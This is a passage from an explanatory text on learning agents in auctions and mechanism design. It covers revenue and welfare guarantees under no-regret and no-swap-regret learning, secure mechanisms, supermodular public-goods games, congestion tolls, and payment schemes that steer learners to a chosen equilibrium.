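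With many items, it may be unrealistic to assume that bidders have no regret. A bidder would have to compare its earnings with what every combination of bids across the auctions would have earned, and *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* cites a result that designing no-regret algorithms for this setting is computationally intractable.

### Where better bounds are known

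In *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016) show that for a single item with fixed values, the best possible guarantee is 63 per cent if bidders sometimes bid above their values and 81 per cent if they never do. In the worst case without overbidding, two bidders value the item at 1 and about 0.73, and the higher-value bidder wins only about 32 per cent of the time.

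A stronger guarantee holds when bidders' values are independent and each rational bidder knows only their own value and the distributions of the others' values. In 2016, Roughgarden and colleagues could place the welfare of the worst equilibrium only between 63 and 87 per cent of the best possible. Jin and Lu (2022) showed in *First Price Auction is $1-1/e^2$ Efficient* that the exact figure is about 86.5 per cent. This guarantee does not extend to learners, because their shared history can make their bids correlated.

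| First-price auction | Guaranteed share of the best welfare |
|---|---|
| Several items at once, no regret | 63% |
| One item, fixed values, no regret | 63% |
| One item, fixed values, no regret, no overbidding | 81% |
| One item, fixed values, no swap regret | 100% |
| One item, independent private values, rational bidders in equilibrium | 86.5% |

The second-price auction is not smooth. Suppose Ben values the item at 1 but always bids 20, while Ana values it at 10 and always bids 0. Ben gets the item free, and Ana would have to pay 20 to win it. Neither has any regret, yet welfare is a tenth of the maximum.

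Banning overbidding restores a guarantee of at least half the maximum welfare. By bidding 10, Ana would earn at least 10 minus the highest bid. With overbidding banned, that bid is at most the winner's value, which is the welfare in that round. If Ana has no regret, her average profit is therefore at least 10 minus average welfare. Her profit can't exceed welfare, so average welfare is at least 5.

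### How low revenue can fall

The smoothness argument works because revenue cancels out, so it doesn't show how the bidders and the seller divide the welfare. The four-bid example from Kolumbus and Nisan shows how uneven the division can be. Two bidders who value the item at 1 always submit the same bid, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 with equal frequency, and each wins half the time. Each earns about 0.271 per round, and the seller collects about 0.46 instead of 1.

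Now suppose one of them commits to a single bid while the other carries on as before. It does best to bid just above one of the four levels:

| Fixed bid just above | Share of rounds won | Profit when it wins | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.46 | 50% | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 0.64 | 75% | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 0.73 | 100% | 0.27 | 0.27 |

All four alternatives earn slightly less than 0.271. A low fixed bid wins too rarely, and a high one overpays in rounds when the rival bids low.

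Feldman and colleagues use this logic to find the lowest possible revenue. Let $F(x)$ be the share of rounds in which the winning bid is at most $x$, and let $u$ be each bidder's average profit. A fixed bid just above $x$ would win at least that share of rounds and earn almost $1-x$ each time. Bidders with no regret can't gain by switching to that bid, so $F(x)$ is at most $u/(1-x)$, which limits how often the price can be low. If prices are as low as this limit allows, the average price is $1-u+u\ln u$. The two bidders share whatever the seller doesn't collect, so the average price is also $1-2u$. Setting these equal gives $u=1/e$ and revenue of $1-2/e$, or about 0.26.

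The same figure holds for any number of bidders with any fixed values, as a share of the second-highest value. Banning overbidding doesn't improve it. Adding bidders raises it if they all have equal values, because each gets a smaller share of the surplus and is more tempted to deviate. With $n$ bidders of equal value, the seller gets at least $1-n/e^{n-1}$ of that value, which is 59 per cent for three bidders, 80 per cent for four and 91 per cent for five. Revenue also approaches the second-highest value when the highest value is many times larger.

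These are worst cases over all no-regret learners. Mean-based learners in a first-price auction pay roughly the second-highest value if their bids settle (see the previous section).

### What low swap regret adds

The bidders in the four-bid example have no ordinary regret but a lot of swap regret. A bidder that added a cent to each of its bids would win every round instead of half, and almost double its profit.

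Feldman and colleagues use a similar swap to prove that bidders with no swap regret pay at least the second-highest value. Suppose the item's lowest sale price is below that value. In the rounds with prices close to this minimum, at least one of the two highest-value bidders wins at most half the time. That bidder could replace its lowest bids with one slightly above the minimum, win all of those rounds and pay barely more. It therefore has swap regret, which contradicts the assumption.

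This proof is about bidders with exactly zero swap regret, but real learners only approach zero. Ipsen and Skoulakis, in *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions*, ask how long the seller has to wait. They assume one item, fixed values between 0 and 1, bids in steps of $1/k$, and no overbidding. If each bidder's average swap regret is at most $\varepsilon$, they prove that average revenue is at least

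$$v_2-\frac{3}{k}-2\varepsilon k^2,$$

where $v_2$ is the second-highest value. To bring the last term down to a target loss $\delta$, bidders who use the best general-purpose algorithm need on the order of $k^5/\delta^2$ rounds. Extending the earlier proofs would have given a number of rounds that grows faster than any fixed power of $k$.

With bids in whole cents and a target loss of 0.05, the new bound is still about 4 trillion rounds, leaving out constants. At one auction per millisecond, that would take more than a century. Actual learners seem to be much faster. In simulations with ten bid steps and three bidders, revenue came within 0.1 of the second-highest value far sooner than the roughly 10 million rounds the bound gives. Ipsen and Skoulakis conjecture that the loss from swap regret is proportional to $\varepsilon$, without the factor of $k^2$. If they are right, the 4 trillion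 rounds would fall to about 40,000.

### When nobody is sure what the item is worth

So far, each bidder has known its own value. In many auctions, bidders are uncertain about a value they all share, such as the resale price of a painting, and some may know more than others. *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond* (Zhang, 2024, revised October 2026) studies a seller who knows how this common value is distributed but not what the bidders know about it. An auction's guarantee is the lowest average revenue it can bring in, whatever the bidders know and whichever coarse correlated equilibrium they play.

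Suppose an item is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, and two bidders can both see which. They bid 0 when it is worthless and 1/3 when it is worth 1, so each earns 1/6 on average. A fixed bid just above 1/3 would win every round, including those with worthless items, and would earn no more than 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, so neither bidder has any regret. Yet either bidder could earn more by bidding slightly above 1/3 only when the item is worth 1.

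Zhang's formula gives a guarantee of only about 0.04 in this example, although the item is worth 0.5 on average. This guarantee is also the most a first-price seller can count on if it knows only that the average value is 0.5 and the maximum is 1.

The next table compares no-regret learners with Bayesian bidders, who make full use of what they know. In both cases, the common value is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.

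| Number of bidders | Guaranteed revenue, no-regret learners | Guaranteed revenue, Bayesian bidders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.047 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.094 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.145 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.192 | 0.237 |
| 100 | 0.242 | 0.249 |

Both guarantees approach 0.25 as the number of bidders grows. In the worst case with two learners, both bid 0 whenever the value is below about 0.67, so the seller gives the item away two-thirds of the time. A reserve price prevents this. The best reserve, about 0.148, more than doubles the guarantee, to 0.106. A reserve of 0.5 or more reduces the guarantee to zero, because the bidders can then stay out without regret.

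Changing to a second-price auction would also reduce the guarantee to zero, because one bidder can always bid 1 while the others bid 0, and nobody has any regret. The same counterexample applies to Bayesian bidders.

Zhang's figures for learners are probably pessimistic for modern advertising software, which usually uses information about each item. If an algorithm has low regret even against rules that use some of this information, the guarantee lies between the two columns.

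### Judging a market by its regret

Hartline recommends that regulators test for low swap regret when checking whether pricing algorithms compete. A seller's algorithm can achieve low swap regret whatever its competitors do. Requiring only low ordinary regret would allow every coarse correlated equilibrium, including ones that are bad for the other side of the market. A strategic opponent can also steer some no-regret learners towards such outcomes.

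The four-bid example shows that the result of an auction audit can depend on which kind of regret it tests for. Suppose an auditor sees the bids but not the values, and looks for a value that would explain them, as Nekipelov and colleagues did with the Bing data. Any value between about 0.92 and 1 implies no ordinary regret, so both bidders pass that test even though the seller is losing more than half of its normal revenue. Both would fail a test for swap regret, because even the most favourable value leaves each of them with a swap regret of about 0.11 per round.

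## Rules under which learning settles where the designer intended

Many outcomes are consistent with low regret, so a designer who wants a particular one has to consider how agents learn when choosing the rules. Economists worked on this problem before software agents became common, because people in laboratory experiments also learn by trial and error. Many of their examples concern public goods, such as a park that everyone can use whether or not they helped pay for it.

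### How a dominated lie survives

*Implementation, Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies and Evolutionary Dynamics* (Cabrales and Ponti, 2000) examines a mechanism by the economist Tomas Sjöström. Players who discard weakly dominated actions, and then any strictly dominated ones that remain, end up telling the truth, but players who learn by trial and error may not end up doing so.

In the simplest example, Ana, Ben and Cara divide one unit of a good. Ana and Ben always want more, but Cara's ideal share is either a third or a half. All three know which, but the designer doesn't. The designer wants to give Cara whichever of those two shares isn't her ideal, so she has a reason to lie. The mechanism asks all three to report Cara's ideal.

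Suppose it is a half, so the designer wants equal shares. Ana and Ben each get nothing unless their own report matches Cara's. When Ana and Ben agree with each other, Cara's report has no effect on her own share. When they disagree, she gets a half by telling the truth and a third by lying. Telling the truth is therefore weakly dominant for her.

Suppose Ana and Ben each start by telling the truth 10 per cent of the time, and Cara 20 per cent. Honesty helps Cara only when the other two disagree, which happens in 18 per cent of rounds, so it is worth 0.03 per round to her. Lying is worth about 0.14 per round to Ana and to Ben, because it usually matches Cara's report. They settle on the lie long before Cara has learned to be honest, and after that they no longer disagree, so she has nothing to learn from. Under the replicator dynamic, a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, Cara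 ends up honest only about a quarter of the time. She usually gets a half, and Ana and Ben a quarter each.

Random experimentation doesn't always fix this. Cabrales and Ponti added a small, constant amount of it and assumed that Ana's and Ben's experiments were truthful half the time. The lie remained a stable outcome only when Cara's experiments were truthful less than about 2.2 per cent of the time.

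The learning rule matters more. If everyone plays the best reply to the average of past play, they end up reporting truthfully from any starting point that gives every report some weight. Even a tiny chance of disagreement then makes Cara fully honest, whereas a gradual learner barely responds to it. Cabrales and Ponti cite an experiment by Chen and Tang in which gradual reinforcement rules fitted people's behaviour better than best-reply models did, so the pessimistic case of gradual learning may be more realistic. But *Evolutionary Selection against Iteratively Weakly Dominated Strategies* (Bernergård and Mohlin, 2019) gives conditions under which gradual dynamics do remove such strategies, and applies them to first-price auctions and price competition between two firms.

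### Removing the bad equilibria

One response is to use only rules with no bad equilibrium in which agents could get stuck. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, call a mechanism secure if everyone has a dominant strategy that leads to the intended outcome and every Nash equilibrium leads there too.

The pivotal mechanism, a relative of the second-price auction for yes-or-no projects, fails this test. Suppose a bridge would bring Ana a gain of 6 and cost Ben 4, after each has paid a share of the building costs. The designer builds it if the reported gains exceed the reported losses, and anyone whose report changes the decision pays what the other person reports losing from that change. Honest reports get the bridge built. But suppose Ben claims a loss of 10 and Ana claims a gain of only 1. Ana could get the bridge only by claiming more than 10 and paying 10, so she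 keeps her claim at 1. Ben pays 1 for blocking the bridge, which is better than losing 4, so he doesn't change his claim either. An honest report from Ana would raise Ben's payment to 6 and give him a reason to back down, but it would earn her nothing until he did.

Saijo and colleagues prove that a secure mechanism exists exactly when honest reporting is dominant and a further condition, the rectangular property, holds. This property requires that if everyone lies, and each person would do just as well by switching alone to the truth, the outcome is the same as if all had been honest. The bridge example violates it because both people are indifferent between lying and switching to the truth, yet the bridge goes unbuilt. The second-price auction also violates the property, because a losing bidder can change what the winner pays without affecting its own payoff.

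Suppose Ana and Ben are now choosing the size of a garden, and each loses the square of the difference between the actual size and their ideal size. The designer picks the average of their reported ideals and charges each person the loss implied by the other's report. If Ana misstates her ideal by $d$, she is worse off by $d^2/2$ whatever Ben reports, so reporting truthfully is now strictly dominant, and she gets evidence of this in every round.

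Cason, Saijo and colleagues compared two mechanisms of these kinds in the laboratory in *Secure Implementation Experiments* (2006). Healy reports in *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design* (2005) that both members of a pair in their experiment told the truth about half the time in the pivotal mechanism and 81 per cent of the time in the secure one. Earlier tests of the pivotal mechanism had found less truth-telling. In one by Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac, only a tenth of reports were truthful, and 13 of the 20 participants never told the truth. Kawagoe and Mori raised the rate of truthful reports to 47 per cent by giving participants a table of payoffs.

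The comparison supports secure mechanisms, but it can't show which feature made the difference, because the secure mechanism both had a single equilibrium and lowered an agent's payoff for every lie. The lower payoff is probably more important for learning agents, since it gives them a reason to stop lying before they reach any equilibrium.

Another objection is that security is too strict a requirement, because some bad Nash equilibria may never occur in practice. *Empirical Equilibrium* (2018) develops a test that keeps only behaviourally plausible equilibria, roughly those that people could approach while making mistakes with large losses less often than mistakes with small ones. This would allow more mechanisms, but the designer would have to trust a theory of which mistakes participants make.

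### Games in which learners move together

A game is supermodular if each player wants to raise its action when the others raise theirs. Suppose all actions lie between 0 and 10, and the best reply to everyone else playing 0 is 1.2. Higher actions by others can only raise the best reply, so nothing below 1.2 is ever a best reply, and in games with smoothly peaked payoffs each lower action is strictly dominated. Once learners have dropped those actions, the lowest remaining best reply is higher, so they drop more. The same process works downwards from 10. Play settles between the lowest and highest Nash equilibria, and if there is only one equilibrium, the learners converge to it.

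This argument applies to any learning rule that drops strictly dominated actions, including mean-based learning. Healy proves a similar result for players who respond to the average of any fixed number of recent rounds.

A designer can sometimes make a game supermodular by changing a single number. In the public-goods mechanism that Groves and Ledyard proposed in 1977, each of $n$ people requests an amount $m_i$, possibly negative, and the size of the public good is the total, $y$. If each unit costs $\kappa$, person $i$ pays

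$$\frac{\kappa y}{n}+\frac{\gamma}{2}\left[\frac{n-1}{n}\,(m_i-\mu_{-i})^2-\sigma_{-i}^2\right],$$

where $\mu_{-i}$ and $\sigma_{-i}^2$ are the mean and variance of the other people's requests. People thus pay an equal share of the cost, plus a penalty for departing from the others' average, minus a rebate that depends on how much the others disagree. The punishment parameter $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalties and rebates, which always sum to zero.

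Suppose three neighbours are planning a park that costs 3 per unit, and that when the park has $y$ units, one more is worth $7-y$ to each of them. The best size is 6 units, which they reach in equilibrium by requesting 2 each. If they instead request 1, 2 and 3, and the penalty parameter $\gamma$ is 6, the neighbours who requested 1 and 3 each pay a penalty of 3, and the one who requested 2 receives 6. If $\gamma$ is 0.3, each penalty is only 0.15.

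When the others' total request rises by one unit, a further unit of park is worth 1 less to each neighbour, but the penalty for adding it falls by $\gamma/3$. The game is therefore supermodular when $\gamma$ is at least 3. The table shows what happens if all three neighbours start by requesting 1 and then always play the best reply to the previous round. It also includes Mark Walker's mechanism, which has no such penalty and sets each person's price per unit from two other people's requests.

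| Rule | Park size, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groves–Ledyard, γ = 0.3 | 3 | 10.5 | −0.75 | 16.1 |
| Groves–Ledyard, γ = 6 | 3 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Groves–Ledyard, γ = 100 | 3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Walker | 3 | 12 | −6 | 30 |

With little or no penalty, each neighbour tries to make up most of the shortfall alone, and together they overshoot by more each time. A moderate penalty stops this. A very large penalty keeps everyone so close to the others' last requests that the park takes about 15 rounds to get halfway to its best size. Supermodularity guarantees convergence, but the convergence can be slow. It also isn't necessary for convergence, since best replies in this example converge for any $\gamma$ above 0.75.

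### What happened in the laboratory

Chen and Plott (1996) found in *The Groves-Ledyard Mechanism* that people's play converged faster and more steadily when the punishment parameter, $\gamma$, was high than when it was low. Chen and Tang then ran seven sessions of 100 rounds with $\gamma$ at 1 and seven more with it at 100, and compared both with Walker's mechanism. The high setting did best on efficiency, convergence and stability, followed by the low setting and then Walker's mechanism.

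Chen and Gazzale (2004) tested how close to supermodular a game has to be for play to converge. They used a mechanism by Hal Varian for settings in which one party's actions affect another, and varied a parameter that makes the game supermodular once it reaches a threshold. Play converged much better at the threshold than far below it, but about as well just below it. Going far above it brought no significant improvement. A designer who can only estimate people's preferences therefore has some room for error. But the threshold rises with the number of participants, as the formula suggests. In simulations with many learning agents, Arifovic and Ledyard found that convergence did not depend on group size as long as the parameter grew in proportion to it.

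Healy tested five public-goods mechanisms under the same conditions, with participants who knew only their own preferences. A model in which people respond to the average of the last few rounds predicted their choices better than equilibrium did. Play came close to equilibrium in the Groves–Ledyard mechanism and under plain voluntary contributions, where the equilibrium provides inefficiently little of the public good. Play didn't settle in Walker's mechanism or under a proportional tax.

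The most efficient of the five was a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which works like the garden example. Only half of the decisions in it were truthful, but most of the untruthful ones earned the same payoff as the truth would have. In this version people described their preferences with more than one number, so different reports could lead to the same outcome.

### Charging for the harm done now

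In work published from 2002 onwards, the economist William Sandholm took a different approach, which he called evolutionary implementation. The designer watches what people do and charges each of them for the harm their current choice causes others, without asking them to report anything.

Suppose 100 drivers choose between a wide road that always takes 50 minutes and a short road that takes half a minute for each driver on it. Without a toll, drivers move to the short road until it is no faster than the wide one. Nearly everyone ends up on it, and the total travel time is about 5,000 minutes. The best split is 50 drivers on each road, which reduces the short road's travel time to 25 minutes and the total to 3,750.

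If 80 drivers are on the short road, each of them adds half a minute to the journeys of 79 others. The toll is therefore worth 39.5 minutes, on top of a 40-minute drive. A driver who switches to the wide road saves 29.5 minutes' worth of time and money, and total travel time falls by the same amount. If only 30 drivers are on the short road, the toll is low enough to attract more drivers. The toll changes with traffic until each road carries 50 drivers.

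However traffic is split between the roads, a driver's private saving from switching matches the total saving, so any process in which drivers gradually move to the cheaper road also reduces total travel time. The toll makes this a potential game, in which a single quantity, here total welfare, rises whenever any player improves its own payoff. The designer needs to know how traffic affects travel times, but not which road each driver prefers or how each driver learns.

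There are two main limits. First, if dozens of drivers respond to the same toll at once, they can overshoot, as the neighbours did with the park. Second, when people benefit from making the same choice, as with competing technical standards, welfare may have several peaks, and gradual learners can stop at a low one.

### Equilibria that learners can find

Walker's mechanism can drive learners away from its Nash equilibrium even when that equilibrium is unique, as it is in the park example. Dütting, Kesselheim and Tardos (2014), in *Mechanism with unique learnable equilibria*, therefore look for mechanisms with only one correlated equilibrium. Learners with vanishing swap regret always approach the set of correlated equilibria, so if the set has one member, they approach that member. If that member is a single combination of actions, they play it in nearly every round.

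Dütting and colleagues prove uniqueness for a large class of mechanisms in which each participant has one private number, such as a cost. The class includes some procurement auctions and forms of price competition. Participants may be risk-averse.

A designer can often easily check whether a mechanism has this property. Hartline notes that linear programming can find the correlated equilibria of two-player games efficiently. For a game of moderate size with known payoffs, the designer can compute the worst correlated equilibrium before launching the mechanism. However, the guarantee requires low swap regret, and low ordinary regret is not enough.

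### What stability costs

Secure mechanisms are rare. Saijo and colleagues found some that maximise total value when the designer can use payments and choose any quantity of a good. For yes-or-no decisions, no secure mechanism in their standard setting does. When people vote without payments on an issue where each has a favourite point on a scale, every secure rule is either inefficient or a dictatorship.

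Payments that make honesty strictly better may also leave a surplus that the participants can't keep. In the garden example, ideals of 2 and 6 lead to a size of 4, and Ana and Ben each pay 4. To preserve their incentives, Ana's rebate must depend only on Ben's report, and Ben's only on Ana's. No pair of such rebates always adds up to what the designer collected. The congestion toll has a milder version of this problem. With the best split, travel time plus the toll is equivalent to about 50 minutes for each driver on the short road, the same as before, so all the gain goes to whoever collects the toll. An equal rebate to all 100 drivers would share the gain without affecting which road they choose.

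The Groves–Ledyard mechanism balances its budget, but it relies on large penalties while people are learning, and it doesn't guarantee that everyone gains from taking part. Walker's mechanism does guarantee this in equilibrium, but in Healy's experiment play under it was so unstable that participants often ended up with less than they started with.

Learning also takes time. Saijo (2004), in *Design Science*, argues that a mechanism has hardly any practical use if it needs a hundred repetitions with the same people. This objection is strong for a town planning a park, but much weaker for software that can play a hundred rounds in seconds, provided that the participants and their preferences stay the same for long enough.

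## Payments that lead learners to a chosen equilibrium

Sometimes the designer can't change the rules of the game. A broker can't change the terms of someone else's auction, and a network manager can't easily replace a protocol that every machine already runs. But either can offer participants money on top of what the game pays. Large enough offers can bring about almost any outcome, so the designer's problem is to find the smallest payments that work.

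### Offers that nobody collects

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies a designer who can influence participants only by promising them non-negative payments that depend on what everyone does. She can't fine them or forbid any action, and she assumes only that they avoid weakly dominated actions. The k is the amount she ends up paying.

Suppose Ana and Ben each send a job to one of two service providers. A sole user gets 6 from the fast provider or 4 from the slow one, and sharing a provider halves these amounts. The designer wants them to use different providers, so she promises to pay Ana 10 if both choose the fast one, and Ben 10 if both choose the slow one. Ana now does best with the fast provider whatever Ben does, because she gets 13 instead of 4 if he also chooses it, and 6 instead of 2 if he doesn't. Ben does best with the slow one, because he gets 4 instead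 of 3 if Ana chooses the fast one, and 12 instead of 6 if she chooses the slow one. If both choose what is best for them, they use different providers and the designer pays nothing, because each payment was promised only if they shared one.

For a target combination of actions $z$, Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest possible price is

$$k(z)=\sum_i \max_{x_i}\big[u_i(x_i,z_{-i})-u_i(z)\big],$$

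where $u_i$ is person $i$'s payoff without promises and $z_{-i}$ means that everyone else plays the target. Each term is the most that one person could gain by leaving the target alone. The designer has to match that gain, and she really does pay it. Her promises for all other situations can be as large as she likes, because they never fall due. In a pure Nash equilibrium (one without randomising) nobody gains by leaving, so the price is zero. Every other combination of actions costs something. Keeping both Ana and Ben on the fast provider would cost 2 per round, because each would gain 1 by moving to the slow one.

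The promises cost the designer nothing only because Ana and Ben work out the consequences in advance. Learners find out what a promise is worth by trying different actions, and the designer has to pay them while they do. The general construction also makes the target only weakly dominant, because a promise that pays when others depart from the target gives no advantage once everyone else has settled on it. The low bidder in the second-price auction was in a similar position and stopped learning.

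### A bonus that makes the target strictly better

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2024) pose the same problem for learners in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* and call it steering. A designer watches no-regret learners play the same game for $T$ rounds and may pay them after each round. She succeeds if two quantities go to zero as $T$ grows. One is the average realised payment, which excludes offers that nobody takes up. The other is the gap between the observed frequencies of the outcomes and the target. If the target is a single combination of actions, this gap is twice the share of rounds in which the players choose a different combination. The designer knows the game and an upper limit $R(T)$ on each player's regret, but not the learning rules.

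Take first a game in which everyone moves once, at the same time, with payoffs between 0 and 1. The target is a pure Nash equilibrium. The designer pays player $i$

$$p_i=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if everyone plays the target,}\\ 1+\alpha & \text{if } i \text{ plays the target but someone else does not,}\\ 0 & \text{if } i \text{ does not play the target.}\end{cases}$$

The 1 is a promised payment of the kind Monderer and Tennenholtz used, and $\alpha$ is a small bonus for playing the target at all.

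The stag hunt is a standard example of a game with a good equilibrium and a bad one. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A hunter who chooses hare gets 1/2 whatever the other does. If both choose stag, each gets 1, but a hunter who chooses stag alone gets 0.

| | Other hunter chooses stag | Other hunter chooses hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hare | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stag, without payments | 1 | 0 |
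| Payment for choosing stag | α | 1 + α |
| Stag, with payments | 1 + α | 1 + α |

Without payments, stag is worth choosing only if the other hunter chooses it more than half the time. If both start out choosing it 40 per cent of the time, stag earns 0.4 on average and hare earns 0.5, so hunters who learn gradually drift towards hare. With payments, stag earns $1+\alpha$ whatever the other hunter does, which makes it strictly dominant. Once both have learned to choose stag, each receives a payment of only $\alpha$ per round.

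The argument for other games has two cases. If everyone else plays the target, player $i$ can't gain by deviating, because the target is an equilibrium, and deviating would also forfeit $\alpha$. If someone else deviates, playing the target gives player $i$ at least $1+\alpha$, and no alternative gives more than 1. In both cases, the target action is better by at least $\alpha$.

In the stag hunt, stag would be strictly dominant even without the bonus, since a hunter who leaves the good equilibrium loses 1/2. The bonus matters when the target equilibrium leaves a player indifferent, like the low bidder in the second-price auction. A bonus of 0.01 for bidding its value of 0.5 would give that bidder a reason to bid honestly in every round. But the designer would have to know that value to offer the bonus, and if she already knew the bidders' values, she would have little need for an auction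 to reveal them.

### How much it costs and how long it takes

A player who leaves the target loses at least $\alpha$ compared with staying, and that loss counts towards its regret. A limit on regret is therefore also a limit on how often players can leave. Let

$$\varepsilon=\frac{4nR(T)}{T}$$

for $n$ players, where the 4 allows for the fact that payments widen the range of possible rewards. The share of rounds off the target is then at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$. Each player's average payment is at most

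$$\alpha+\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha},$$

which consists of the bonus plus the compensation for rounds in which somebody else leaves. A large bonus is expensive because the designer pays it in nearly every round, and a small one is expensive because the players take longer to respond. The sum is smallest at $\alpha=\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which limits both the average payment and the gap to $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

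With two players and a regret limit of $\sqrt{T}$, the figures are as follows.

| Rounds | ε | Bonus α | Limit on average payment and on gap | Limit on total paid to each player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.283 | 0.57 | 5,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.008 | 0.089 | 0.18 | 179,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0008 | 0.028 | 0.057 | 5.7 million |

After a million rounds, the players have been off the target at most 9 per cent of the time. This limit is proportional to the square root of average regret, which shrinks as $T^{-1/2}$ over $T$ rounds. The limit therefore shrinks only as $T^{-1/4}$, and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The limit on total payments grows as $T^{3/4}$, so the payments can add up to a great deal of money even though the average payment per round shrinks towards zero.

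This is pessimistic for the stag hunt. Even without the bonus, a hunter loses at least 1/2 each time they choose hare, so after a million rounds, at most about 1.6 per cent of rounds can have missed the target, and each hunter has collected less than 0.016 per round in payments on average. Both figures shrink as $T^{-1/2}$. The rate is slower because the scheme also covers equilibria in which some player is indifferent. A designer who can choose among several good equilibria should prefer one in which each player would clearly lose by deviating.

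### Why a fixed budget can fail

Promises of payment cost nothing with rational participants, but Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough to steer every set of no-regret learners to a chosen equilibrium. Their proof uses a game with two equilibria, such as the stag hunt.

Suppose the designer can spend at most $B$ in total, and two hunters see her offers before each round. For the first $B^2$ rounds, they play any equilibrium of the game with the offers included. After that, they both hunt hare whenever that is an equilibrium, which it is unless the designer offers a lone stag hunter more than 1/2. If she does, one hunts stag, the other hunts hare, and she has to pay. She can afford this at most $2B$ times, after which they both hunt hare forever.

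These hunters satisfy the regret limit because they can have regret only from the rounds in which they collect. There are at most $2B$ such rounds, fewer than $2\sqrt{T}$ once $T$ exceeds $B^2$. With a budget of 100, they are at the bad equilibrium in all but at most 10,200 rounds. A no-regret learner's total number of mistakes may keep growing, provided that mistakes become rarer, and these hunters use the permitted mistakes to exhaust the budget.

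Nobody is likely to build such hunters. Two hunters who use multiplicative weights would be much cheaper to lead, because once each chooses stag well over half the time, stag earns more than hare even without payments, and the designer can stop paying. But she would have to know the learning rule to rely on this.

### Games with several moves

In poker or a negotiation, players move several times and see only part of what the others have done. A strategy is a plan for every situation that might arise, but a single round reveals only the moves the players actually made. What the designer can achieve depends on whether she sees the full plans or only those moves.

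The payer may see the players' plans if she runs the software. Monderer and Tennenholtz give the example of a system administrator who deploys users' programs and can read but not alter them. For this case Zhang and colleagues use three payments. The first is the bonus $\alpha$ for following the target. The second is the difference between what a player's plan would have earned if everyone else had followed the target and what it did earn, so each player's rewards are the same as if the others were already following the target. The third is a top-up that keeps the total from going below zero, and the player can't influence it. No single payment exceeds 3, and the average payment and the gap again shrink as $T^{-1/4}$.

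The constants are much worse, though. The bound on both quantities is $3|Z|\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $|Z|$ is the number of ways the game can end. With two players, a regret bound of $\sqrt{T}$ and 100 possible endings, the designer would need about 64 trillion rounds to bring $3|Z|\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ down to 0.3. Zhang and colleagues say they did not try to improve the constants, so a better analysis might reduce this figure considerably.

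If the designer sees only the path of play, no fixed cap on single payments works for every game. The proof uses a stag hunt with many players, each of whom chooses stag or hare without knowing whether they are hunting alone or with the others. With 20 players, there are 21 equally likely cases. In 20 of them, one player hunts alone and gets 1/2 for hare or 0 for stag, while the others get 0. In the last case, all the players hunt together, choosing one after another from a random starting point. If anyone chooses hare, the hunt ends and everyone gets 0, but if all choose stag, each gets 1.

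It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose stag, and this is the best one, but it is also an equilibrium for everyone to choose hare. Suppose they are all choosing hare. A player who switched to stag would lose 1/2 in one round out of 21, or about 0.024 per round, and the designer has to make up the loss. She has two places to do it:

- She can pay players who choose stag when they hunt alone. But they will also do this in the good equilibrium, so she would have to go on paying them 0.024 per round each, for ever.
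- She can pay a player who starts the joint hunt with stag and is followed by someone who chooses hare. This never happens in the good equilibrium. But it happens to any given player in only one round out of 420 even when all the others choose hare, so the payment would have to be at least 10, in a game where nobody can otherwise earn more than 1.

The second event becomes even rarer with more players, so every cap fails in some game, even if the players have zero regret.

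Zhang and colleagues get round this by letting the payments grow. If everyone has followed the target along the path of play, each player gets a small bonus. If anyone has left it, each player who has not gets a large payment $P$. The target need not be dominant under this scheme, so the proof instead relies on $P$ being large enough to make players very reluctant to be the second to leave. A player considering leaving therefore faces opponents who nearly always follow the target, and gains nothing by leaving against such opponents. The largest payment grows as $T^{1/8}$, while the average payment shrinks only as $T^{-1/8}$.

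With 100 possible endings and the same regret limit, the guarantee first applies after about 6.6 trillion rounds. By then, play would be extremely close to the target, but $P$ would be 800 and the average payment could still be as high as 2, twice the most a player can earn in the game itself.

So far the designer has known the target in advance. She can compute the best equilibrium first, but in a large game this takes far longer than one step of a learning algorithm. Zhang and colleagues also let her search for it during play with a no-regret algorithm that weighs her objective against the players' incentives to deviate. The guaranteed bounds then shrink as $T^{-1/6}$. She also doesn't need to know which alternatives the players are considering. If they consider only some of their possible strategies, she ends up with the best outcome that is stable against those.

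| Setting | Average payment | Gap | Largest single payment | Rounds needed to halve the payment limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move each | $T^{-1/4}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ | fixed | 16 times as many |
| Several moves, designer sees plans | $T^{-1/4}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ | fixed | 16 times as many |
| Same, but she finds the target during play | $T^{-1/6}$ | $T^{-1/6}$ | fixed | 64 times as many |
| Several moves, designer sees only the path | $T^{-1/8}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ | grows as $T^{1/8}$ | 256 times as many |

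Zhang and colleagues left open the case where the designer sees only the path of play and also has to find the target as she goes. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) solves this case under a stronger assumption about how the players learn, even when the designer doesn't know their payoffs. Apart from logarithmic factors, the gap shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$ and the average payment as $T^{-1/8}$.

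### Targets that need advice

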